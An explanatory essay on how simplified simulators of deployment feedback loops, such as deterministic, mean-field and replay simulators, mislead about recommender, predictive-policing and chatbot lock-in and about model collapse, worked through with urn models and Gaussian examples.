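# How simplified deployment simulators mislead about AI feedback loops

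## Deployment loops and the simulators that model them

A deployment loop is a cycle in which a deployed AI system changes the behaviour or data around it, and the changed data then shape the system's next version or output. Recommender systems, credit scores, traffic forecasts and chatbots are all part of such loops, because people react to what these systems show them and developers later train on records of the reactions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the idea its usual name in machine learning, calling a prediction "performative" when it influences the outcome it is about. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) contrasts recommendations, which tend to come true because users click on whatever ranks highly, with traffic forecasts, which can make themselves wrong because drivers jam the recommended road.

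A simulator of such a loop runs the cycle forward on invented or recorded users, so that a developer can see where it leads before real users reach that point. Every simulator leaves things out. Some omissions reverse the result while others are harmless, and the difference is often hard to tell from the output alone.

### A news app as a loop

Take a news app that ranks stories, logs which ones readers click, and retrains its ranking on the log. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, reduced a loop of this sort to something small enough to solve on paper, with one reader and one divisive issue. Each article is either for (+1) or against (−1). The reader's opinion $o$ is a number between −1 and 1, and after each article it moves to

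$$o(t+1) = \alpha\,o(0) + \beta\,o(t) + \gamma\,p(t),$$

where $o(0)$ is the prejudice the reader arrived with, $p(t)$ is the article's position, and the three weights add up to 1. The reader clicks with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,o\,p$, so agreeable articles get more clicks. The app compares the click record of the two sides and shows the more successful one, except in a small fraction $\epsilon$ of cases, when it shows the other side to keep learning.

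The state of a loop is everything one needs to know now to work out what can happen next. Here it consists of the reader's opinion and four counters, which record the number of articles shown and the number clicked for each side. The update rule turns the present state into the next one, using the opinion formula, the click probability and the app's method of choosing articles. The counters stand in for retraining, since yesterday's clicks determine today's ranking. The outcome of interest is whatever the decision depends on. The app's owner will probably look at the click-through rate, while a regulator may care more about how far the reader's opinion ends up from where random articles would have left it.

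A closed-loop test lets the system's outputs affect its later inputs, while an open-loop test leaves out that effect. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) classify feedback loops by what the outputs affect. A decision can change who uses the system, what those people are like, what the system can measure about them, what happens to them, or which examples enter the training data.

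Pinterest ran into the last kind. *Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017) reports that the company trained its first ranking model on logs from before any such model was in use. Months later, the logs covered only items that this model had ranked highly, and a new model trained on these logs with the same features could not beat the old one. The engineers suspected the loop and began to reserve a small share of traffic for random, unranked results, which were worse for the users who got them but provided good training data.

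### Why developers simulate

The alternative to simulation is to test the system on real people. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes a live test on a fraction of traffic as the ideal, but says that it takes a lot of engineering, can give users a worse service, and is hard to repeat because online metrics drift. Outsiders often cannot run one. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) gives lack of access to real platforms as its reason for simulating, and a regulator without special powers is in much the same position.

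Timing also makes feedback loops hard to study. In *Studying the societal impact of recommender systems using simulation*, Lucherini, Sun and colleagues point out that worries such as filter bubbles are about repeated interaction over long periods, so a measurement at one moment reveals little about the mechanism. The platform also changes as a whole, so there is no unchanged copy to compare it with.

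Companies simulate deployment to catch faults before customers do. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that at the digital bank Nubank, a batch of 100 simulated customer-service conversations took under ten minutes and exposed failed tool calls, but did not test persistent state or side effects. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, which takes past conversations and regenerates only the next reply with the unreleased model.

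### Five simplifications

In the news app, chance enters through the reader's clicks and the app's occasional exploring. A deterministic simulator has no randomness, so the same starting point always gives the same result. With chance included and parameters that Rossi and colleagues use ($\alpha=\gamma=0.15$, $\beta=0.70$, $\epsilon=0.05$), about half of readers who start with no prejudice settle around +0.45 and the other half around −0.45. If every random draw is replaced by its average, such a reader stays at zero. That is also the average result when the app picks articles by coin toss, so the personalisation seems to do nothing. Rossi and colleagues decline to work out the average path because it would describe neither group.

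A mean-field simulator tracks population averages and lets each individual respond to the average instead of to particular others, so it can miss how individuals change. *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan, 2023) models a similar news loop in a large population. In one case that the paper solves exactly, the app draws each reader's recommendation at random from the same bell curve that describes the readers' opinions, and never changes it. If readers give almost no weight to their original views, each drifts to the recommended position. The population ends up with the same bell curve as before, so a survey would find no change, although the typical (root-mean-square) reader has moved by about 1.4 standard deviations. Even a simulator that tracked the whole distribution would miss this unless it followed individuals, as agent-based models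 do.

A linearized simulator replaces curved responses with straight lines. The news app's real response is close to a switch, because once one side's click record overtakes the other's, that side gets nearly all the recommendations. A linearized version would instead make the share of favourable articles rise in proportion to the reader's opinion. For the unprejudiced reader, a shallow line then brings the opinion back to zero, and a steep one pushes it past the end of the scale. No slope gives two separate resting points. The same holds for retraining in the simplest case that Hardt analyses, where each new predictor is a fixed signal plus a multiple of the current one, $f_{t+1} = s + b f_t$. Unless $b=1$, this rule has exactly one fixed point, $s/(1-b)$, and retraining converges to it from any start when $|b|<1$.

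Replay, the method of Li and colleagues, simplifies deployment by holding user responses fixed. They start from a log in which Yahoo's front page had chosen uniformly at random among $K$ articles. For each logged visit, they check which article the new algorithm would have picked, and they keep the visit only if the choices match. They then count the clicks in the visits they kept. They prove that this gives an unbiased estimate if visits are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. The reader in the news app violates this assumption because every article shifts the opinion behind the next click. OpenAI's regenerated replies have a similar gap because no user ever answers them, and Williams and colleagues call the method a single-turn approximation.

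A simulation that stops too early can place a reader on the wrong side of an issue. Rossi and colleagues show one run in which the app at first recommends mostly articles against, but later settles on articles for. Leaving out retraining has a related effect, because the recommender never learns from behavior it has influenced. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) lists this as a common oversimplification in recommender simulators. With periodic retraining restored in a simulated online shop, individual purchases became more varied while overall demand concentrated on fewer items. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), the rate at which users adopt recommendations mainly affected the baseline level of diversity and had much less effect on how diversity changed over the long term, so a snapshot could easily capture the baseline and miss the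 long-term trend.

### Stable states, basins and tipping points

A stable state is one that the system returns to after a small push. The unprejudiced reader has two, near +0.45 and −0.45. A stable state's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the loop leads to it, although chance can move a reader across the boundary, especially early on. Bistability means having two stable states under the same conditions, so which one the system reaches depends on its history. With the parameters above, any reader whose prejudice lies between −0.9 and +0.9 can end up in either stable state. This leads to lock-in, where favourable clicks bring favourable articles, which keep the opinion favourable, and the state sustains itself even though the opposite one was just as possible at the start.

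Tipping points and hysteresis are easiest to see in a graph, and Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, supply a clean one. In their model people choose between working alone, which builds skill, and working with AI, which erodes it. AI-assisted work also loses value as more people use similar tools, an effect they call crowding. Put the benefit of AI along the bottom of the graph and the share of people using it up the side. A solid line of stable states starts at the left, runs low, and ends at a benefit of about 0.925. Another solid line starts at the right, runs high, and ends at about 0.325. Between those two values the lines lie one above the other, and a dashed line of unstable states joins their ends. A population that starts above the dashed line climbs to the upper state, and one that starts below it sinks to the lower.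 (This is slightly too simple: starting skill matters as well, so two populations with equal adoption can part ways.)

As the benefit rises slowly from a low value, adoption stays low until 0.925 and then jumps. This is a tipping point, a threshold past which a small further change moves the system to a different long-run state. When the benefit falls again, adoption stays high until 0.325. This is hysteresis, which means that reversing the cause does not undo the change. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) gives a reason for the gap, using a related model. When nearly everyone uses AI, the few who do not are mostly recent returners who have yet to regain their skill, so giving up AI looks unattractive. Frigerio and colleagues draw their graph with a crowding cost of 0.25. If that cost rises past about 0.98, the two lines merge and the jumps disappear.

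Chatbots may also have a tipping point. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models one chatbot and $N-1$ users, where the chatbot learns from each user with weight $\lambda_1$ and each user trusts the chatbot with weight $\lambda_2$. Users treat the chatbot's view as independent evidence, although it already includes their own views, so they count those views twice. Beliefs converge on the truth if $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$ is at most 1, but do so with probability zero if it is above 1. A hundred users with both weights at 0.1 are exactly at the threshold. Qiu and colleagues use "lock-in" only for irreversible entrenchment. This is stricter than a deployment decision needs, since a state that is very hard but not impossible to leave can do most of the same harm.

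### When a simplification misleads

A simulator misleads when its errors change a deployment decision, not merely when it gets a number wrong. This can happen in two ways. In a false reassurance, the simulation shows no problem, the system is deployed, and the problem appears among real users. In a false alarm, the simulation shows a problem that the real loop would not have produced, and people lose a useful system or put up with an unnecessary restriction.

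Whether a shortcut misleads depends on the question. Suppose the news app's programmers remove chance from their simulator: it always shows the favourable article first and uses averages from then on. Every unprejudiced reader now ends at +0.45, with a click-through rate of about 70 percent, against 50 percent for random articles. With chance restored, readers split into two opposing camps, but the rate is still about 70 percent in both. The simplified simulator is therefore good enough for an owner who only wants to know whether personalisation increases clicks. It would falsely reassure a regulator who asks whether the app can drive identical readers to opposite sides, because it sends them all to the same side.

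Pagan and colleagues simulate versions of a recommender that an open-loop test on launch-day data would misjudge. In one version, the system starts by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Feedback from clicks gradually corrects the bias, which is gone after 50,000 steps, so the test would raise a false alarm. In another version, users who get no recommendation leave, and newcomers tend to resemble the users who remain. The less interested group shrinks from 504 of 1,000 users to 89, which the test would miss.

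Replay has a mixed record. Li and colleagues found that it agreed well with live tests on Yahoo's front page. But replay keeps only about one visit in $K$, so an algorithm is tested on far fewer readers before each news story goes stale, which takes from a few hours to two days. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) gives this as the most likely reason why an algorithm that ignored readers' characteristics won a news-recommendation contest scored by replay.

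### Prediction and demonstration

How much a simulator may leave out also depends on what it is for. *Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021), which is otherwise critical of how recommender researchers simulate, illustrates this with two old models unrelated to AI. One is a physical model of San Francisco Bay that the US Army Corps of Engineers built in the 1950s to find out whether a proposed dam would make the city's water supply more secure. Pumps imitated the flow of water, and the engineers calibrated them carefully against measurements from the bay. The model indicated that the dam would not help the water supply and would do disastrous ecological damage downstream.

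In Thomas Schelling's model of neighbourhood segregation, simulated residents have one simple preference, for neighbours like themselves, and that alone is enough to produce segregated patterns. The model resembles no actual city, but its simplicity makes it convincing, because nothing else in it could have caused the result.

The Bay model predicts how a particular real system will behave, so it has to reproduce whatever conditions matter there. Schelling's model shows that a mechanism can work, and more realism might only have obscured that mechanism. Faulting Schelling for leaving out house prices would be a mistake, and using the model to forecast where a city's residents will live in ten years would be a worse one. The news-app model of Rossi and colleagues, who call both their user and their recommender very stylised, is like Schelling's. It shows that personalisation can split identical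 readers, but it does not estimate how many readers of a real app will split. OpenAI's simulation is like the Bay model, since Williams and colleagues forecast rates of misbehaviour and then check them against real traffic after release.

Many simulators fall between recorded logs and full simulation, the two ends of a spectrum described in *Multiversal Simulacra* (Ekstrand, 2021). Moving toward full simulation gives the researcher more control but less contact with observed behaviour. For full simulations, Ekstrand recommends changing the assumptions and running the simulation again. Results that hold across the plausible range do not depend much on getting any one assumption right, but a result is highly tentative if a modest change shifts it substantially.

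## Deterministic simulators and lock-in by chance

A deterministic run of the news app never shows identical readers splitting into two camps. With a simpler loop, the Pólya urn, we can calculate exactly what such a run misses. The urn is a standard model in probability theory, and some models of deployed AI are mathematically equivalent to it.

### The Pólya urn

An urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds a new ball of the same colour. The colours could represent two songs on a chart, and each draw a listener who picks a song with probability proportional to its past plays.

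The first draw is a coin toss, and it leaves red with a share of 2/3 or 1/3. If red came up, the next draw is red with probability 2/3. After two draws the red share is therefore 3/4, 1/2 or 1/4, with probability 1/3 each. The pattern continues. Any particular sequence of $n$ draws with $k$ reds in it has probability

$$\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!},$$

and there are $n!/(k!\,(n-k)!)$ such sequences, so every $k$ from 0 to $n$ has the same probability, $1/(n+1)$. As the urn fills, each new ball moves the share less, and the share settles down. The value it settles on is uniform between 0 and 1. Half of all runs end outside the range from 25 to 75 percent, and one run in ten leaves a single colour with more than 95 percent.

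A deterministic simulator replaces each draw with its average. If a share $x$ of the $n$ balls is red, the simulator adds $x$ of a red ball and $1-x$ of a black one, so the new red share is $(nx+x)/(n+1)=x$. If there is one ball of each colour at the start, the red share stays at one half forever. This is the correct average over all real runs, but hardly any individual run follows it.

More data reduces the problem only if it is there at the start. With $n_r$ red and $n_b$ black balls at the start, the final share of red follows the Beta$(n_r, n_b)$ distribution. This distribution is flat for one ball of each color and narrows around the starting share as the two numbers grow. With 100 of each, 95 percent of runs end between 43 and 57 percent red.

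### Police patrols

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, use the urn to study software such as PredPol, which forecasts crime from recorded incidents to guide police patrols. In their simplest model, one officer visits area A or area B each day, with probability proportional to each area's recorded incidents. If the officer finds a crime, that area's record grows by one. The other area's record stays the same because no officer was there to find crime.

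When both areas have the same crime rate, the patrol model is a Pólya urn in which many days add no ball. The long-run split of patrols is a random draw from a Beta distribution whose parameters are the two areas' initial incident counts. Two identical areas that start with one recorded incident each can therefore end up with any split. Choosing the area to patrol by coin toss each day would soon show that the crime rates are equal.

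When the rates differ, say 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B, Ensign and colleagues prove that all patrols end up in B. A deterministic equation gets this right. If A has a share $x$ of the $n$ recorded incidents, the expected change in $x$ in a day is

$$\frac{(\lambda_A-\lambda_B)\,x(1-x)}{n+1},$$

where $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ are the crime rates. With 10 and 11 percent this is negative for every split, so A's share sinks toward zero. With equal rates it is zero for every split, so a deterministic run stays wherever it began. Someone who ran only the deterministic version would find the runaway loop between unequal areas and get a false reassurance about equal ones.

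Even in the unequal case, the equation describes the eventual outcome better than the path to it. The pull toward B weakens as records accumulate. Starting from one incident in each area, the deterministic path gives B nine-tenths of the patrols only after about 31 billion incidents have been recorded there. Over any period a police department would care about, early luck matters far more than that pull. After 10,000 recorded incidents, A, the slightly safer area, still gets more patrols than B in about 30 percent of runs.

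Lock-in happens faster when crime rates differ more between districts and when the simulator forgets past incidents sooner. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland districts that started with 609 and 379 recorded incidents and had estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. They deleted one percent of the record each day. Patrols in proportion to crime would have given the busier district 56.7 percent of the force, but the runs converged on sending it everyone. They also ran 300 one-year simulations of PredPol's own model, and its predictions varied widely between runs and did not settle on the correct split.

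The random split between equal areas also disappears if the record gives any weight to crimes reported by residents, who report them whether or not an officer is nearby. In the equal-rate model, each area then gets half the patrols in the long run. In the 10-and-11-percent case, with equal weight on reports and patrol discoveries, the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive gives A 46.4 percent of patrols, against a correct 47.6. This assumes that reports track true crime rates, which Ensign and colleagues doubt.

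The proposed remedy is to discard some of the incidents that patrols find. If area A gets 90 percent of visits, the software drops 90 percent of the incidents officers discover there. The expected change in A's share $x$ then has the sign of $\lambda_A(1-x)-\lambda_B x$, so any split tends to move toward the true ratio of crime rates. This also makes the deterministic simulator much more trustworthy, because the loop now has one stable state and the effect of early luck fades.

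*Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments* (2020) applies the same urn model to individual defendants whom an algorithm scores repeatedly, where each high-risk score makes another more likely. Two people who start with identical scores can end up with very different ones.

### A chatbot and its users

The belief model of Qiu and colleagues, in which a chatbot and its users learn from each other, has a threshold at $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2=1$. The role of chance is less obvious here than in the urn model, but the failure does not appear at all in a deterministic simulator.

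Each user tries to estimate a number $\mu$ and gets one noisy observation of it per round. A belief consists of a mean and a precision, which is the reciprocal of the variance and measures confidence. In the trust matrix $W$, the entry $w_{ij}$ is the factor by which agent $i$ multiplies the precision that agent $j$ reports, so 0 means ignoring $j$ and 1 means using $j$'s reported precision unchanged. With one chatbot and $N-1$ users who never talk to each other, $W$ has $\lambda_1$ wherever the chatbot listens to a user, $\lambda_2$ wherever a user listens to the chatbot, and zeros everywhere else.

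Let $p_t$ and $\hat\mu_t$ be the precisions and means that agents get from their own observations, and $q_t$ and $\hat\nu_t$ the ones they hold after listening to others. With products taken agent by agent, the update is

$$q_{t+1}=p_{t+1}+Wq_t,\qquad q_{t+1}\hat\nu_{t+1}=p_{t+1}\hat\mu_{t+1}+W(q_t\hat\nu_t).$$

Fresh evidence $p_t$ grows in proportion to $t$, while recycled confidence grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2}$ per round, the largest eigenvalue of $W$. When this factor exceeds 1, recycled confidence eventually outweighs new evidence, and errors in the first observations become permanent. Qiu and colleagues ran the model 15 times at each of three values of $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$ (0.9, 1.0 and 1.1). At 0.9 the runs approached the truth, and at 1.1 every run settled on a false value.

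If we replace each observation with its mean, $\mu$, then $\hat\mu_t=\mu$ in every round, and the second equation is the first one multiplied by $\mu$. If the agents start with no beliefs, $\hat\nu_t=\mu$ at all times, for any trust matrix. The false lock-in disappears, and the population grows extremely confident in the right answer. A developer looking at this output might conclude that more trust in the chatbot is better, because the agents become certain sooner.

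Keeping the noise and averaging over many runs does not help either. The precisions $q_t$ depend only on $W$ and the number of rounds, not on what anyone observed, and the second equation is linear in the beliefs. The average belief across runs therefore obeys the noiseless equation and equals $\mu$. Each run is wrong, but the errors cancel out in the average. This is a variance-driven failure, meaning one caused by random variation around an average that looks fine. It shows up only if one plots where each run ended, and rarer bad outcomes take more runs to detect.

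A deterministic run can still reveal a related problem. If all users start with the same wrong belief, that belief persists above the threshold and fades below it, with or without noise.

Users can have zero probability of converging on the truth and still end up very close to it. With 100 users whose errors are independent, and both trust weights raised from 0.1 to 0.105, the equations give a typical permanent error of about 1.6 percent of the error in a single observation. Users would be about as accurate if they pooled all the evidence properly and stopped after about 41 rounds. With both weights at 0.3, the equivalent is about two rounds. If users share their errors, as people who read the same news might, the permanent error is ten times larger, because averaging across users no longer reduces it.

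Qiu and colleagues also built a natural-language version of their simulation. One hundred agents, each played by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano, hold opinions on four topics from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. They consult an "authority", played by the same model, which has read the group's opinions. On all four topics, the group's opinions clustered near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. On whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring from the US Supreme Court, the agents began in two camps and were nearly unanimous after 200 rounds.

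This is weaker evidence for lock-in by chance than it looks. The prompt told agents to take an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words, which could push opinions to the ends of the scale without any feedback. The eight runs also differed in topic or starting opinions. Isolating chance would require running the same topic from the same opinions many times and checking whether some runs ended at 0.1 and others at 0.9.

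The evidence from real users is mixed. WildChat is a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with a ChatGPT mirror site over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the users' concepts were, concentrating on those to do with morality, politics or religion. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend bent downward at all three dates when the site switched to a newer model version, but other measures gave conflicting results for the last switch. When they followed heavy users individually, all six measures showed a decline after switches, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. They call the evidence early-stage. Even a clear drop in diversity would not show that anyone had come to believe something false.

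### Agents that copy each other's samples

Groups of AI agents allow a cleaner test because researchers can rerun them. In a naming game, agents meet in pairs and try to agree on a name, with nobody in charge. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) reports that groups of 24 agents run by large language models (LLMs), choosing among ten names, settled on a shared name within about 15 rounds for every model but one.

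Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, asks what breaks the tie when no agent prefers any label. In Tanaka's model, each agent's belief $x$ is a list of probabilities for $K$ labels. At each step, a random speaker $S$ sends a message $y$ to a random listener $L$, whose belief moves to $(1-\alpha)x_L+\alpha y$, where $\alpha$ is how quickly agents adapt. The message is the speaker's full list of probabilities in one version and a single label drawn from that list in the other, so the two messages are equal on average.

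If everyone starts undecided, the full-distribution version never moves. To follow the sampled version, Tanaka tracks polarization $U$, the sum of the squares of the population's average probabilities, which is $1/K$ when all labels are level and 1 when everyone agrees. Compared with full-distribution messages, sampling adds

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{N^2}\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[1-\lVert x_S\rVert^2\right]$$

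to the expected change in $U$ at each step. Here $\lVert x_S\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squares of the speaker's probabilities, so the term is positive unless speakers are already certain. One agent's arbitrary pick becomes the next agent's evidence. Tanaka calls the result memetic drift, after the random drift of gene frequencies. Sending $m$ sampled labels instead of one divides the term by $m$.

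Passing probabilities between simulated agents takes less compute than generating text and gives smoother curves, but in this model it removes the random draws that are the only cause of agreement. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem while still saving compute. It computes in advance the probability that an LLM picks each of two words, for every possible memory of its last five encounters. The simulated agents look up the probability and then draw a word at random.

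Agents usually have some slight preference, and then luck and preference compete. Suppose a small bias $h$ tilts what speakers say toward one of two labels. Starting from a tie, that label wins with probability of about

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Gamma}},\qquad \Gamma=\frac{mNh}{\alpha}.$$

With $h=0.01$, an undecided speaker picks the favoured label 50.25 percent of the time instead of 50. If $\alpha=0.2$ and $m=1$, that label wins about 60 percent of runs with 8 agents and nearly every run with 800. Bias begins to outweigh chance, the crossover from drift to selection, at around $\alpha/(mh)$ agents, which is 20 here.

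Tanaka ran groups of 8 and 800 GPT-4o agents choosing between "Dog" and "Cat". The winner changed from run to run with 8 agents but was consistently "Cat" with 800. A deterministic simulator that included the slight preference would predict "Cat" in both cases, and so would be right only about the large group. If there is no preference, $\Gamma=0$ and the result is a coin toss at any size. A larger population only takes longer to settle on a winner, since the number of interactions needed grows as $N^2$. Runs with 2 to 32 agents, using GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, roughly followed that rule, though with only five trials per setting.

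No single population size is large enough to rule out chance for every model and word pair. Flint and colleagues found that the outcome became fully predictable with just two agents when Llama 3.1 chose between "short" and "tall", but chance still mattered at around 10,000 agents when QwQ-32B chose between "Black" and "White". The predictable winner can also differ from the word that agents favour individually. For one pair, individual Llama agents leaned toward one word, but groups of six or more leaned toward the other.

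### Technologies and hit songs

Economists studied this problem long before AI. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, examined technologies that improve as more people adopt them. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauges, since a gauge is more useful to a railway when its neighbours use it too. Arthur showed that small random events can lock a market into one technology, and that ordinary knowledge of supply and demand is not enough to predict which one. He also showed that standard taxes or subsidies may not easily reverse the result.

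Robin Pemantle's *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* models such markets as urns. If adopters choose each technology with probability proportional to its current market share, the market behaves like Pólya's urn and settles at a random split. If the probability is proportional to a higher power of market share, one technology takes the whole market, and early luck decides which. For example, when two technologies compete and the power is two, a technology with two-thirds of users attracts four-fifths of new ones. A deterministic simulation of this market stays at an even split if it starts there, but if it starts at 51 to 49, the leader takes the whole market. It never shows an early leader losing, which happens often in runs of the random process while there are few adopters.

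Critics of Arthur, in an essay carried by FindLaw, object that in this literature lock-in means being stuck with something worse than an available alternative, a much stronger claim than that history affected the outcome. The urn supports only the weaker claim, because its colours are equally good.

It is hard to check whether people behave like this, because a market has only one history. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) created several in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Their website, Music Lab, let 14,341 participants listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. In each of two experiments, the site assigned about 1,400 people to an independent group that saw no information about other people's choices, and about 700 to each of eight "worlds", where participants saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded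 each song. All counts began at zero. In the first experiment the songs appeared in random order on a grid, and in the second the eight worlds saw them ranked by downloads.

In both experiments, all eight worlds had more unequal download shares than the independent group. Different songs also became hits in different worlds. To measure this, the researchers took the difference in a song's market share between each pair of worlds and averaged it over pairs and songs. Two groups of 700 people will differ somewhat even without influence, so the researchers also split the independent group in half 1,000 times and computed the same difference. The worlds differed significantly more than the halves did, and the gap was wider in the second experiment, where popular songs were listed at the top. Participants were 36 percent female in the first experiment and 74 percent in the second, so the ranking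 may not explain all of that increase, although Salganik and colleagues doubt that recruitment had a substantial effect.

Quality still mattered. The songs that did best in the independent group rarely did badly elsewhere, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. A deterministic simulator that knew each song's quality would probably predict the extremes of the chart well and the middle badly. In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, the experimenters inverted the songs' true popularity. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, as one would expect if early luck can also last.

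### When a deterministic limit can be trusted

Despite all this, engineers and scientists use deterministic equations for large random systems all the time, and usually with good reason. The justification is a theorem that Thomas Kurtz proved around 1970. Take a population of size $N$ in which a change $l$ (one user joining, say, or one switching sides) happens at rate $N f(x,l)$ when the population shares are $x$. The average motion is then

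$$\frac{dx}{dt}=F(x)=\sum_l l\,f(x,l).$$

*Fundamental Results on Fluid Approximations of Stochastic Process Algebra Models* (2010) gives a version of this result that requires the total rate of change to be bounded, $F$ not to vary too abruptly, and the starting shares to approach a fixed value as $N$ grows. Under these conditions, the largest gap between the random and deterministic paths up to any fixed time $t$ shrinks to zero with probability one as $N$ grows. *Strong Gaussian approximation of metastable density-dependent Markov chains on large time scales* (2020) shows that the fluctuations are of order $1/\sqrt N$, or about 1 percent for 10,000 users and 0.1 percent for a million.

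The news app fails two of these conditions. It has one reader, so $N$ is not large, and its recommendations switch abruptly from one side to the other. The theorem also requires each event to cause only a small jump. *Differential equation approximations for Markov chains* (2007) distinguishes jumps of order $1/N$, whose randomness averages out, from jumps of order $1/\sqrt N$ at the same rate, whose randomness does not. A news story that reaches every user on the same day causes a larger jump than either.

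A deterministic simulator can mislead when it starts from an even split, even if all the conditions hold. Suppose the even split is an unstable equilibrium, as in the market where adopters follow the square of market share. Chance creates an imbalance of about $1/\sqrt N$, and feedback multiplies it by $e^{rt}$ for some growth rate $r$, so it is no longer small after a time of about $\ln N/(2r)$. If the imbalance doubles every month, this takes between six and seven months with 10,000 users and a little over 13 with 100 million. Kurtz's theorem remains true, since for any fixed date a large enough $N$ keeps the imbalance small, but the $N$ required grows exponentially with the date. If feedback neither amplifies nor corrects an imbalance, as in Tanaka's model without bias, chance takes longer to produce a large one, roughly $N$ rounds.

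Deterministic simulators have the same weakness when a product launches with only a handful of users. *On the emergence of random initial conditions in fluid limits* (2015) considers a population that starts very small compared with the size $K$ it could reach. Over a fixed time window, the deterministic limit is zero, because a few users out of millions are a negligible share. Over a time that grows like $\log K$, the population takes off and then follows the deterministic equation, but from a random starting point that depends on what happens by chance to the first few individuals. This randomness mostly makes the takeoff date uncertain for a single growing product, but it can decide which of two rivals wins.

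A deterministic run is much more reliable when the system is well inside the basin of a stable state. Feedback there shrinks random errors, and the 2020 paper shows that the approximation with small bell-curve fluctuations can stay accurate for very long periods. Chance fluctuations can eventually push even such a system out of the basin, but the time this takes typically grows exponentially with $N$.

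The relevant $N$ is the number of independent events that feed the loop, which can be far smaller than the number of users. If a developer retrains a chatbot on 4,000 rated conversations, each round of training has random errors on the order of 1.6 percent, even if the chatbot has a hundred million users.

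## Random error that accumulates when models train on their own output

Each round of retraining adds random errors, which the next round can correct or build on. The errors accumulate when a generative model trains on text or images that an earlier version produced, which becomes more likely as more model output appears on the web. This loop needs no reaction from users, so the effect of random error is easy to study on its own.

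### A bell curve that trains on its own samples

We start with a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean 0 and variance 1. In each generation, we draw $n$ samples from the current curve, compute their mean and variance, and use those values for the next curve. With infinitely many samples, the computed values equal the true ones, so every generation is identical to the first. The loop is therefore stable in a simulator that assumes infinite samples.

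With $n=100$, each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor:

$$V_{t+1}=V_t\,R_t,\qquad R_t=\frac{\chi^2_{99}}{99}.$$

Here $\chi^2_{99}$ is the sum of the squares of 99 independent standard normal draws (99 rather than 100 because the mean is also estimated). The factor $R_t$ has mean 1, because the variance estimate is unbiased, and variance 2/99. $R_t$ is also independent of $V_t$, so the average variance over all runs stays at 1 at every $t$.

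A typical run behaves differently because the errors multiply. A rise of 10 percent followed by a fall of 10 percent leaves 99 percent, not 100. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, and for a factor near 1,

$$\log R\approx (R-1)-\tfrac12(R-1)^2.$$

The first term averages zero and the second averages minus half the variance of $R$, so log variance falls by about 1/99 per generation on average. In a typical run, the variance halves in about $99\ln 2 \approx 69$ generations. The average variance across runs stays constant, but these small losses add up without limit, so the variance in any one run goes to zero with probability one.

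A few runs with very high variance keep the average from falling. After 500 generations the median variance is about 0.006, and the 6 percent of runs with variance still above 1 account for about 94 percent of the average. The standard deviation across runs is then about 148, so the average of 1,000 simulated runs has a standard error of nearly 5, while the true average is 1. The unbiased estimate partly hides the problem, because if the simulator divided by $n$ instead of $n-1$, the average variance would also fall, by 1 percent per generation.

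The mean also drifts. Each generation moves it by a random amount with variance $V_t/100$. Since $V_t$ averages 1, the expected squared distance from the starting point grows by 0.01 per generation without limit. But in a typical run the steps shrink along with the variance, and the mean settles. In half of all runs, the final mean is within about 0.8 original standard deviations of the true mean. The same few extreme runs raise both averages, so the average variance understates how much variance a typical run loses, and the average squared error overstates how far its mean drifts.

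### The model-collapse claim

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made this kind of loop famous in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, calling the result model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses the rare cases in the tails of the original distribution. In late collapse, it converges to a distribution that barely resembles the original, often with much less variance. They attribute collapse mainly to sampling error, which would disappear with infinite data. They name models too simple for the data and flaws in the training procedure as secondary causes that infinite data would not remove.

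For the Gaussian loop with a fixed sample size, they prove that the variance goes to zero with probability one and that the expected squared distance from the original distribution grows without limit. They also study a simpler loop in which each generation draws $M$ items at random, with replacement, from the previous dataset. Rare items disappear quickly. When $M$ is large, an item that appears once has a 37 percent chance of being absent from the next dataset, and it cannot return once it is lost. The chance that it has been lost rises to 73 percent after five generations and 84 percent after ten.

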